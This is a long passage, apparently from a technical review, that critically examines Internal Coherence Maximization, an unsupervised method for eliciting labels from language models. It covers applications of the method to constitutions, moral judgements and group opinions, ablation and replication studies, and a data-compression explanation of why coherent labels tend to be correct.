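Under the proposal, people would choose the principle, and the model would use ICM to judge whether individual answers follow it. This division is sensible because people may be able to agree on a principle, such as a ban on misleading users, even when they can't tell whether a particular technical answer is misleading.

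A coherent set of labels could still reflect a misreading of the constitution. Suppose the constitution requires the assistant to respect a user's choices even when they are unwise, but the base model strongly associates good responses with discouraging risk. Labels that favour cautious responses would then score well for coherence, and only someone who compared them with the constitution would notice the problem. That comparison becomes harder as the responses become more difficult to judge.

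According to the revised paper's ethics statement, the assistant experiment demonstrated the combination empirically, but this overstates the result. The experiment showed that ICM can supply labels for a brief, familiar description, which the model could largely follow from its existing idea of a good assistant. A stronger test would use two constitutions that call for different labels on some of the same pairs, and check whether the labels change only for those pairs.

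No such test appears to have been published. The closest later work is *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which gives a model the full text of Claude's constitution and several responses to a prompt. The model explains in two or three sentences which response best follows the constitution, then names it. The researchers also turn the constitution's principles into separate criteria for grading each response, with weights that developers can adjust. Developers can then see which principle raised or lowered a score, whereas ICM's labels give only the overall verdict. But the model judges each prompt on its own, so the work doesn't test whether making the verdicts cohere would bring them closer to what the constitution's writers meant.

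## Moral judgements and the opinions of particular groups

The golden label for a claim such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" can only record what some people judged, whereas whether San Francisco gets less rain than Boston doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Two 2026 studies applied ICM to labels that record people's judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues tested it on moral judgements, and Mahbub and colleagues used it to predict the opinions of particular countries and political groups.

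### Everyday norms

Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM on four open base models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. They compared ICM's labels with zero-shot answers from the base and chat versions of each model, answers from chat models given many human-labelled examples in the prompt, and answers from models fine-tuned on human labels.

The first benchmark, the Commonsense Norm Bank, comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which also introduced Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgements. The yes/no statements in Norm Bank started as rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, an advice column and similar sources. A program then made false versions by reversing the judgement, so that protecting other people's feelings was described as rude instead of kind. The 2021 paper presents the labels as a record of the crowdworkers' values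 and doesn't endorse them as correct.

ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models. Zero-shot, the smaller Llama base model did barely better than guessing and the larger one reached about 75%, while their chat versions scored about 8 points higher. Fine-tuning the base models on ICM's labels improved accuracy a little further, and for three of the four models, it worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. However, according to the study's description of its baselines, the human labels were used to fine-tune chat models and ICM's labels to fine-tune base models, so that comparison varies the starting model as well as the labels.

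Alizadeh and colleagues don't say which consistency rules they used. The obvious rule for Norm Bank is that a statement and its reversed version can't both be True, but it would rarely have applied. A random sample of 2,024 from Norm Bank's roughly 478,000 yes/no statements would contain only about four complete pairs. If that was the rule, mutual predictability determined the labels almost entirely on its own.

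### Accuracy by moral framework

The second benchmark, ETHICS, sorts its scenarios by moral theory. Alizadeh and colleagues used four of its five parts, leaving out virtue ethics. One commonsense question is whether feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog was clearly wrong. In deontology, which concerns duties, one question is whether not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for failing to prepare for a meeting. A justice question is whether cleaning the boss's house every day is a good reason to deserve a new car, and in the utilitarian part the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant.

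The table gives the accuracy in per cent of zero-shot prompting and then of ICM, for the combinations that the study reports in figures.

| Model | Commonsense | Deontology and justice | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 → 86 | about 58 → 80 | 52 → 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | below 80 → 94 | 76 → 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 → 96 | – | 49 → 60 |

ICM beat every baseline except fine-tuning on human labels, and further training on its own labels closed that gap on most tasks. The larger Llama was about 12 points more accurate on average than the smaller one, but OLMo2, with 13 billion parameters, did about as well as the larger Llama.

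Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their own example doesn't require this. It compares two afternoons of hide and seek with a younger brother, one that made him giggle and one that tired him out enough for a nap. The prompt also mixes two concepts, since its question is which statement is more useful but the claim to be labelled is that one is more pleasant. This alone could lower accuracy.

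The high scores on the other parts come from easy cases. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, items without strong agreement among annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain, and divisive subjects such as capital punishment. Results on the remaining items show that a base model knows widely shared norms of English-speaking countries, but not which labels ICM would produce where thoughtful people disagree.

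### Rights and social bias

The third benchmark combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as homeless people and Norwegians, to produce 8,094 statements. Each has a current-world version ("women have the right to equal pay") and an ideal-world version ("women should have the right to equal pay"). A model errs when it fails to affirm a right for a group.

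On average, base models made errors on 11.97% of statements, chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. ICM cut errors by more than 60% for appearance, continent of origin, race and socioeconomic status. It helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. All the methods made far fewer errors on the ideal-world versions.

All 38 statements in the ideal-world test are worded so that True is correct. A method that labelled everything True would therefore get a perfect score, and ICM is prone to doing that when its rules are weak. In the current-world test, seven of the 38 statements describe abuses, such as being held in slavery, so labelling everything True would give an 18% error rate. The overall averages seem to come from the current-world test, in which case ICM's 4.1% error rate must reflect some ability to distinguish rights from abuses.

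With the current-world wording, a model that answers False to the claim that people from North Korea have the right to peaceful assembly may simply be describing conditions there, but the benchmark counts the answer as bias.

ICM also had an advantage over the baselines. The baselines judged one statement at a time, while ICM labelled each statement in light of others, many of which stated the same right for a different group. Labels that treat every group alike are easy to predict from one another, so ICM was optimizing something close to what the benchmark measures. Alizadeh and colleagues deliberately did no fine-tuning here, so the result concerns only ICM's labels on these templates. It doesn't show whether a model trained on such labels would treat groups more equally when, for example, screening job applications.

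### From a survey question to a prediction

Mahbub and colleagues want to predict the views of particular groups, which they call personas. A persona can be a country, a political affiliation or a type of user. They run a separate ICM search for each persona with a base model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, and put the resulting labels in the prompt of the chat version of the same model. They use a base model because earlier work found that base models reflect the values of different countries better than chat models do. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses data from the World Values Survey, also reports that post-training erases differences between cultures.

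One survey question asks whether women should have equal rights with men. With Brazil as the persona, the two possible answers become two claims:

1. The majority of people from Brazil would answer "Should".
2. The majority of people from Brazil would answer "Shouldn't".

The answers exclude each other, so the rule is that the two claims can't both be labelled True. ICM prompts the base model with other labelled claims about Brazil and gets the probability that it assigns to True for each of the two claims. Suppose this is 0.95 for the first claim and 0.20 for the second (the numbers are invented). ICM then labels the first True and the second False, and the labels don't contradict each other.

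The chat model's prompt contains a description of the persona, these labelled claims about Brazil as examples, and a claim about a new question, such as whether the government should do more to reduce inequality. The model's prediction is correct if it matches the most common answer among Brazilians in the survey.

The wording of the claims doesn't quite fit this standard. Mahbub and colleagues kept questions with up to three answers. If a country splits 40, 35 and 25%, the golden label for the first answer would be True even though no answer has a majority.

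### Results on four datasets

GlobalOpinionQA has 180 questions with answers from 13 countries. OpinionQA uses Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, here divided into Democrats, Republicans and Independents. In Persona-Tailoring, the model chooses which of two responses a type of user would prefer, such as someone who wants short, factual answers. OvertonBench consists of open questions about American politics. ICM labels candidate answers as representative of a political group or not, and the chat model writes its own answer using those labelled representative as examples. Another language model then scores how well that answer represents the group.

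The table shows accuracy on held-out questions with Llama 3.1 70B, except for OvertonBench, which is scored from 0 to 5. The zero-shot figure for OvertonBench is the average of the three groups' scores.

| Dataset | Zero-shot (chat) | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | – | 78.7% | 79.2% |
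| OvertonBench | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

ICM's labels worked about as well as golden labels on every dataset. Its small leads on the two surveys mean little, because its accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA ranged from 65.8% to 79.1% across the four divisions of the data. The improvement over zero-shot prompting is larger, and it doesn't seem to come just from showing the chat model the format. On GlobalOpinionQA, examples with what appear to be random labels gave 61.4%, slightly worse than no examples.

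A few examples were enough to beat zero-shot prompting on both surveys. With 20 or 30 examples on GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's labels worked better than golden labels. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that when examples are scarce, labels that fit together give the model a clearer signal than labels that are individually more accurate, and they support this with a control that holds accuracy fixed. ICM's examples also made the chat model more consistent than golden examples did. When asked separately about two opposite answers, it more often accepted exactly one.

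The results with other models were weaker. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models from three families, and ICM fully matched golden labels only with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on GlobalOpinionQA. With the other five, it recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement from golden labels on that dataset. OLMo-3 7B, the smallest model, made worse predictions with ICM's examples than with zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets.

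### Groups that the model knows less well

Averages hide large differences between groups. With ICM's labels, predictions improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Among Americans, predictions improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. ICM's own labels were about 90% accurate for each party and 76% accurate for Independents, who have less of a common position for the model to find.

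Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to some groups being underrepresented in the model's training text. They tried to correct this with a little human input. After a first search, they took the question on which ICM was least confident, fixed its label to the correct answer and searched again. With one such label in each of the four divisions of the data, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. Correcting randomly chosen questions instead gave 42%.

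This is a striking gain from four labels, but it needs to be replicated. All the searches used one random seed, and the detailed comparison covers only Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries with the lowest accuracy and the only ones where the differences were significant. The explanation also fits Britain poorly, since a model's largely English training text should include a great deal about British opinion.

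A George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), reports the same OpinionQA results and slightly lower ones on Persona-Tailoring. It adds a procedure in which people correct the labels after the search, but tests it on a different part of OpinionQA from the main experiment, so the size of any benefit is hard to judge.

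### Recorded answers and values

Mahbub and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that ICM brings out a structure of values that the base model has learned for each group. They argue that a group's position on one issue limits what it is likely to think about related ones, and that a search for coherence can use these connections. They relate this to reflective equilibrium, the idea in moral philosophy that people justify their principles and particular judgements by adjusting them until they fit together. They acknowledge that patterns in text are only a proxy for what people value, and a worse one for regions with little presence on the internet.

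The survey items are a reason for doubt because the claim about Brazil is a factual claim about public opinion. A model can label it correctly as a pollster would, from knowledge of Brazil or from published survey results. Some of this knowledge may not be specific to Brazil. If the usual answer to a question is the same in most countries, a model that predicts it everywhere will often be right. Accuracy on the questions where countries differ would be more informative, but Mahbub and colleagues don't report it separately.

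Coherence is also a stranger goal for a group than for a person, because majority opinions can conflict even when each member's opinions are consistent. Suppose a third of voters want higher pensions and lower taxes and accept a deficit, a third want higher pensions and a balanced budget and accept higher taxes, and the rest want lower taxes and a balanced budget and accept lower pensions. Every voter has a workable position, yet two-thirds of them support each of higher pensions, lower taxes and a balanced budget. A search for coherent labels could get one of these majority answers wrong because it doesn't fit the other two. Using only the most common answer also treats a 51% majority like a 95% one. Mahbub and colleagues say they also compare predicted and actual distributions of opinion, but the figure they cite for this shows accuracy.

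Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning. The objection is that a correct verdict doesn't show why the model gave it. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others that distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

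Delphi learned from well over a million human judgements in Norm Bank. Yet, according to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it judged that torturing a cat in secret is cruel but that torturing one "if others don't see it" is okay. So even if ICM's labels are as good as Norm Bank's human labels, a model trained on them could still give verdicts that depend on irrelevant wording.

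*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some critics have overstated the weaknesses of current models. When frontier models wrote their own criteria for analysing moral cases, they covered 83 to 89% of the considerations in criteria written by people. But those models could write out their analysis, while ICM gets a single word from a much smaller base model.

May and his co-authors propose changing one detail of a scenario at a time and checking whether the verdict changes only when the detail matters, a test that would suit ICM well. For example, the verdict on lying to a spouse should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday. For group opinions, a similar check is to ask members of the group whether the predicted answers represent them. OvertonBench comes closest to this, since its automated scores correlate at 0.88 with human ratings.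 *The Limits of Simulated Societies* warns that simulated responses should never replace engagement with real communities, especially marginalized ones, and Nigeria's results before the four corrections illustrate the risk.

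## Which parts of the method produce the gains

Several parts of ICM could explain its results, including the examples in the prompt, the repair of contradictions and the use of mutual predictability to decide which changes to keep. Researchers test such parts with ablations, which remove or alter one part and leave the rest unchanged. Knowing which parts matter could reduce the computation ICM needs, most of which goes to rescoring the whole set for mutual predictability.

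### The original ablations

Wen and colleagues first ran the search on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B from random, golden or entirely wrong starting labels, then put the finished labels in a prompt and measured test accuracy. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs, and entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. The gains therefore don't depend on the random labels happening to be accurate, and starting with a few correct labels would have added little.

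They then removed the consistency rules, so the search maximized only mutual predictability. Accuracy fell moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every item the same label. Overall, the best runs without the rules were often as good as the best with them, but bad runs became more common. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the method and that the rules mainly prevent collapse. They add that mutual predictability probably captures subtle connections between labels that no general rule could express.

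The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Wen and colleagues tested how much ICM depends on the consistency rules by removing them, but they never removed mutual predictability. They could have done so by letting the search keep every new label, not just those that pass the test on the score. This search would still predict each label from the others, so it would show whether the score adds anything to those predictions. The TruthfulQA result is also hard to interpret because the consistency rule there used the golden labels, so removing the rule also removed that leak.

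### Equally accurate labels with random errors

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues bears more directly on mutual predictability. They created labels with random errors and the same overall accuracy as ICM's, then put each set in the prompt of a Llama base model. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results, so base models' tolerance of wrong labels doesn't fully explain the gains. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

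Suppose ICM mislabels 10 of 100 TruthfulQA claims. Most of those are probably hard claims that the model itself gets wrong, such as the one about Saint Petersburg. Random errors can fall on any claim, including easy ones like the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The model can recognise this claim as false, so labelling it True suggests that the task is about something other than truth. An error that the model shares doesn't cause this confusion.

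The experiment shows that it matters which labels are wrong, as well as how many. But any method that uses the model's own predictions will tend to make errors the model shares, whether or not it maximizes mutual predictability. The random errors may also have introduced contradictions. In a comparison dataset, changing one label in a pair leaves both claims True or both False. Changing a quarter of the labels independently would do this to 37.5% of the pairs. Wen and colleagues don't say whether they prevented these contradictions, so some of ICM's advantage in this test could come from logical consistency.

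### Five possible explanations

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a more thorough study, which they carried out through an Anthropic fellowship and MATS, a research training programme. They identified five components that could explain ICM's performance:

1. Examples in the prompt show the model what the task is and which words to answer with, even if their labels are random.
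2. With bootstrapping, better predictions in one round lead to better prompts in the next.
3. The search may label easy items first, because it tends to reject doubtful labels, and then use them as examples for harder items.
4. Logical consistency rules out many wrong combinations of labels.
5. Mutual predictability favours labels that the model can predict from one another.

They built simple methods from the first four components and compared them with golden labels, using the same datasets as Wen and colleagues. None of the methods calculates or directly optimizes mutual predictability.

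They used each method's labels in two ways. First, they put the labels in a prompt and had the model judge test items. Second, they fine-tuned the model iteratively: a method labeled 512 training items, the model trained on them, and the updated model helped label the next 512. After three passes through the training set, the model judged test items with no examples in the prompt.

### How far random labels go

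The simplest method puts a few training items in the prompt and labels half of them True and half False at random. Shrivastava and colleagues report the results as the share of the gap recovered, which is the method's gain over zero-shot prompting divided by the gain from golden labels. Burns and colleagues used this measure for weak-to-strong generalization, with the weak supervisor as the baseline instead of zero-shot prompting.

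On GSM8K, four examples with random labels gave about 61% accuracy, some 10 points above zero-shot prompting, which implies a zero-shot accuracy near 51%. Sixteen examples with golden labels gave about 68%. Random labels therefore recovered about 10 of the 17 points between zero-shot prompting and golden labels, or about 59%.

Across the three main tasks, prompts with two randomly labelled examples recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many golden examples. Iterative fine-tuning on labels generated this way recovered 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example scored within one point of prompting with golden examples.

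Most of the benefit of showing a base model labelled examples doesn't depend on the labels being correct. Without examples, the model has to work out from one unfinished sentence what kind of text it is completing, so accuracy near 50% is a poor measure of what it knows. Beating zero-shot prompting by a wide margin, as ICM does, is therefore weak evidence for anything specific to ICM.

The Alpaca result is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' finding that ICM's labels always beat equally accurate labels with random errors. If random labels work almost as well as golden ones, a moderate number of random errors should do little harm. The number of examples may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues used up to 160 on Alpaca, and many bad labels could mislead a model more than one does. The two groups also used slightly different prompts.

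Author gender is an exception, where the model was significantly less accurate with random labels than with zero-shot prompting, perhaps because it could already interpret the question and the wrong labels only interfered.

### Bootstrapping round by round

On GSM8K, random labels never raised accuracy above about 61%, while golden labels raised it to 68%. Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping to close this gap. The table shows the procedure they used for their main results.

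| Round | Examples in the prompt | Source of the example labels | Items the model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | a random part of the training set |
| 2 | 8 | predictions from round 1 | another random part of the training set |
| 3, for prompting | 128 | predictions from round 2 | the test set |
| 3, for fine-tuning | 32 | predictions from round 2 | the items for the next stage of fine-tuning |

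In rounds 2 and 3, the examples are a random sample of the earlier predictions, with equal numbers of True and False. This balance prevents the collapse that occurs when ICM runs without its rules, because the prompt never contains only one kind of label. The consistent version of the method also removes contradictions from the training labels after each round.

The number of rounds a task needs seems to depend on how good the first predictions are. On TruthfulQA, accuracy moved closer to the golden-label result with each round. On GSM8K, using zero-shot predictions as examples helped little, and the model needed at least one more round to improve much. This is probably because zero-shot predictions on GSM8K are right about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels. Using them as examples still raises the accuracy of the next predictions to around 60%, and those are the first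 labels that carry much information. On Alpaca, random labels already worked so well that bootstrapping helped little.

More rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. Starting with randomly labelled examples instead of zero-shot predictions also made little difference, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that ICM doesn't need good starting labels.

To test the third component, labelling easy items first, Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the 64 most confident True predictions and the 64 most confident False ones from each batch of 512. When they used one round of predictions as examples, this helped on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. With more rounds, it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three datasets. The likely reason is that the most confident quarter of zero-shot predictions was only slightly more accurate than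 average on GSM8K and Alpaca, so selecting them removed few errors. Labelling easy items first therefore seems to be a minor part of ICM's success.

### What consistency adds

Bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the two most useful parts of ICM.

Enforcing consistency was effective even without bootstrapping. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with contradictions removed almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. A model biased towards True may accept both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which guarantees one right label and one wrong one. Comparing its confidence in the two claims cancels this bias and leaves its actual preference between the responses. In mathematics, the consistency rule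 similarly has the model choose between competing answers, which can be much easier than judging each answer alone.

This advantage requires related items. Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency on the training labels but not on the test predictions, because a user may have only one answer to judge. They also copied the TruthfulQA rule that leaks golden labels, so their results for consistent methods on that dataset, like ICM's, may be too high.

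The fold-based version of ICM used to build the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant has a lot in common with consistent bootstrapping. It uses fine-tuning where Shrivastava and colleagues use prompts, but neither method calculates ICM's overall score. The assistant's results therefore support bootstrapping and consistency at least as much as they support the original search.

Largely the same team later used bootstrapping instead of ICM in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They say its labels are about as accurate and take much less compute to produce. But the evidence for similar accuracy comes from comparing bootstrapping's results with the figures that Wen and colleagues published. Nobody has compared the two methods using the same prompts and code.

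### Larger training sets

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many examples with golden labels as Wen and colleagues used, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments with about 30,000 examples. Fine-tuning on golden labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. Most methods without golden labels didn't improve accuracy, and with some it collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data.

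The collapse happened when the model kept generating new labels as it trained. Each update changes the labels used for the next one, so an error can reinforce itself. Generating all the labels once before training avoided the collapse, but the extra data then didn't improve results for bootstrapped labels or labels from random examples. For zero-shot labels with contradictions removed, fixed labels also gave much worse results than updated ones on the small training sets.

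Shrivastava and colleagues explain that a large fine-tuning run probably teaches the model something new, while unsupervised methods can only draw out what it already knows. A few thousand golden labels mostly show the model which task to do, and the model's own labels can do that almost as well. Tens of thousands can also correct its mistakes. The claim that ICM matches golden labels should therefore include the training set size.

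Wen and colleagues expected their reward models to extend their lead over those trained on a few human labels as the amount of unlabelled data grew. But with Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels were already ahead at 5,000 pairs, and the experiments with 30,000 examples suggest that more unlabelled data would not close that gap. ICM itself was not tested on the larger sets, so its labels might hold up better.

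### Failed attempts to rerun ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with the code that Wen and colleagues released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 items. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other people who had tried the code told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

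Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have given good labels, but a user without golden labels can't tell where the peak is. An accuracy of 46% is close to what giving every item the same label would produce, which is how ICM failed on Alpaca without its rules, but Shrivastava and colleagues don't identify the cause. Knowing how ICM's score changed during the decline would help. If the score kept rising while accuracy fell, the search was working as designed and the score was a poor guide to correct labels. If the score fell too, the fault was more likely in the search or the code.

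Other evidence suggests that ICM can work despite these failures. One of the original researchers replicated the findings with separate code, and the later studies of moral judgements and group opinions obtained accurate labels on other datasets. Mahbub and colleagues may have avoided an occasional collapse by repeating each search from several random starts. But no one has independently confirmed the result that ICM's labels beat human ones on Alpaca, and the most careful published attempt to reproduce those labels failed.

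### Differences in prompts and baselines

The original prompts end in a stray space, which complicates every comparison between ICM and the simpler methods. Llama's tokenizer usually puts a space in the same token as the start of the word that follows it, so a word is an unusual continuation for a prompt that already ends in a space.

Removing the space from the prompt helped more when the prompt contained randomly labelled examples than when it was zero-shot. The simpler methods used the corrected prompt, while the published ICM figures came from the faulty one. Shrivastava and colleagues needed to rerun ICM for a fair comparison, but their reruns failed. ICM might therefore perform somewhat better than the published figures suggest. The fault may also have made random labels look less useful in the original experiments than they are.

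The baseline for author gender changed even more. Wen and colleagues reported 65% accuracy zero-shot and 80% with many golden examples. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, and they don't know why their results differ, though differences in the prompt may be part of the reason. This leaves an unsupervised method a gap of about three points instead of 15, and bootstrapping with either consistency or confident examples closed it.

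The model still predicts an author's gender far better than the five annotators did, but with the higher baseline, it could do so before any search for labels. This makes the task a weaker example of ICM bringing out a skill that simple prompting misses.

### The case against mutual predictability

Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, co-wrote both the revised ICM paper and the study by Shrivastava and colleagues. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, he wrote that the follow-up experiments had increased his doubts that mutual predictability is essential to the results.

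A related experiment at first impressed Roger. It trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B and searched for consistent labels that a probe could predict on examples it hadn't trained on. With only 100 unlabelled training examples, this recovered close to the whole gap on most of the datasets. But CCS, which doesn't search for labels this way, later did about as well. In the prompting results too, a sophisticated method did very well on an ordinary benchmark, and a simple one then turned out to do nearly as well.

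Another reader replicating ICM also found that consistency, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that point the model to a concept, mattered much more than mutual predictability. No published ablation varies the task description, so nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from those words.

### Indirect mutual predictability

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a method can produce mutually predictable labels even if it doesn't explicitly select for them. Bootstrapping chooses each new label because the model assigns it a high probability given earlier ones. The resulting labels will often be easy to predict from one another, so bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without measuring it.

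Earlier work supports this possibility. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) argue that repeatedly prompting a model with its own answers implicitly maximizes the joint probability of those answers. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on GSM8K by 39 points over zero-shot prompting, close to its accuracy when prompted with correct examples. Qiu and colleagues likewise describe simple bootstrapping as an approximate way to maximize coherence.

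Gadetsky and colleagues also fine-tuned models to maximize the joint probability directly. Llama 3.1 8B improved by an average of 23 points over zero-shot prompting on 13 language tasks and matched supervised fine-tuning on six of them. But they had to reward the model for using a range of answers across the dataset, because otherwise it could give every example the same answer. Any method that maximizes predictability seems to need some safeguard against this collapse.

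On this reading, Shrivastava and colleagues showed that ICM's compute-intensive search is unnecessary on these benchmarks, but left open whether mutual predictability is also unnecessary. A developer choosing a method could reasonably leave that question unresolved. The answer matters more for predicting results on harder tasks, where the labels that are easiest to predict may not be correct.

### Coherence with accuracy held fixed

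The best evidence that coherence itself matters comes from Mahbub and colleagues' work on group opinions. They randomly altered ICM's labels for each group until the labels were harder to predict from one another, while keeping overall accuracy within 0.5% of the original. They then gave a chat model the same examples with either the original or the altered labels, averaging the results over five altered sets.

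Mahbub and colleagues report that ICM's labels beat the altered labels by about eight points on both GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA, and by less on their other two datasets. Across six models and four datasets, ICM's labels did better in 23 of 24 combinations. The exception was the weakest model, OLMo-3 7B, on a dataset where every method was close to chance.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA, ICM's labels scored 71.7% and the altered ones 67.0%, a lead of 4.7 points instead of eight. The lead ranged from zero to 8.5 points across the four divisions of the data. The altered labels' score is also about three points above the zero-shot figure, although Mahbub and colleagues say these labels did no better than zero-shot prompting on this dataset.

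This experiment has the same weakness as the one by Wen and colleagues, because the altered labels contain random errors. Suppose ICM labels 84 out of 100 claims about Brazil correctly. Correcting eight of its errors and introducing eight new ones keeps the accuracy at 84%, but the new errors can fall on obvious questions, such as whether most Brazilians support equal rights for women. They can also make two answers to the same question contradict each other. The altered labels are therefore less coherent, less likely under the model and perhaps less consistent, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences lowers performance.

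The result from Mahbub and colleagues also doesn't conflict with those of Shrivastava and colleagues. Mahbub and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, while Shrivastava and colleagues compared bootstrapped labels with golden labels. Bootstrapped labels would probably also beat equally accurate labels with random errors, since their mistakes come from the model too.

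### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would compare sets of labels that all come from the model's own predictions. Researchers could run consistent bootstrapping and ICM many times with different random starts, discard sets that contain contradictions, and group the rest by accuracy. Within each group, they would calculate P(D) for every set, train a model on it and measure test accuracy. GSM8K would suit this test because golden labels clearly beat random ones there and the consistency rule doesn't reveal the answers.

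If test accuracy rose with P(D) among equally accurate label sets, mutual predictability would matter in its own right, as Mahbub and colleagues believe. If accuracy didn't rise, Roger's doubts would look justified, and the gains would come from the model's own predictions and the consistency rules. Calculating P(D) after each round of bootstrapping would show whether it rises with accuracy, as it should if the indirect explanation is right.

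The test doesn't require ICM's search to work, because bootstrapping alone could supply enough different sets of labels. It also takes fairly little compute, because each finished set needs scoring only once.

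## Why coherent labels might be correct labels

ICM and bootstrapping often produce labels that match the golden ones, even though coherent labels can be false. Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation based on data compression. A set of answers takes few bits to encode if the base model assigns it high probability. They argue that if the base model approximates the process that generates correct answers, the set that takes the fewest bits is a good guess at the correct one. They prove several parts of this argument, but the part about training with no labels is a conjecture.

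### Coherence as description length

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ(y) = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, earlier questions and answers) = log₂ P(y₁, …, y_N)

The base model assigns a probability to the first answer with no examples, to the second with the first question and answer as an example, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the joint probability P of the whole set of answers, and χ is the logarithm of P.

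Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a sequence of probability P in about −log₂ P bits. So −χ is the compressed length of the labels when the base model supplies the probabilities. A thousand True/False labels take 1,000 bits if the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, and 152 bits if it gives each one 0.9. Maximizing coherence means finding the set of labels that compresses to the fewest bits.

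The most probable combination of answers can differ from the combination you get by taking the most probable answer to each question. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.30. The other 0.70 is split equally between four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Taken separately, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30), and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on fries, with the same probabilities. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of 0.175, so it takes 2.51 bits to describe, while mayonnaise on both takes 1.74.

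### Searching with Gibbs sampling

There are too many sets of answers to compare them all, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The algorithm picks a question at random, removes its answer and draws a new one from the model's predictions given all the other answers. Before each draw, it raises the probabilities to the power β and rescales them to add up to 1. A larger β favours the more probable answers.

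Qiu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that, in the long run, the sampler visits each set of answers in proportion to P(y)^β. With a large β, it spends most of its time on the most coherent sets. The theorem assumes the sampler can get from any set to any other by changing one answer at a time. They present it as a standard result applied to a new setting. The theorem doesn't cover how long the search takes, and a large β can trap the sampler in one region for a very long time.

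Proposition 4.5 concerns simple bootstrapping, in which the model answers the questions in random order and each answer becomes an example for the next question. If we also assume that the model's predictions stabilize as examples accumulate, the difference between this procedure's distribution and the Gibbs sampler's is at most proportional to |β − 1| when β is close to 1.

The guarantee is strongest at β = 1, where the two distributions are identical. It is also least useful there, because both amount to sampling from the model's joint distribution without favouring the most coherent answers. Always taking the most probable answer corresponds to an infinite β, which the proposition doesn't cover. In the sauce example, that procedure never finds the mayonnaise pair.

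The fold-based version of ICM also resembles Gibbs sampling. But Qiu and colleagues specify that every round should start from the original model, and ICM's Algorithm 3, as printed, doesn't do this. They warn that repeatedly training the same model on its own answers usually makes it collapse.

### How ICM's score differs

ICM calculates the probability of each label given all the others, not just the earlier ones. Statisticians call the product of these probabilities a pseudo-likelihood and use it in place of a joint probability that is hard to calculate. The labels that maximize the pseudo-likelihood may not maximize the joint probability.

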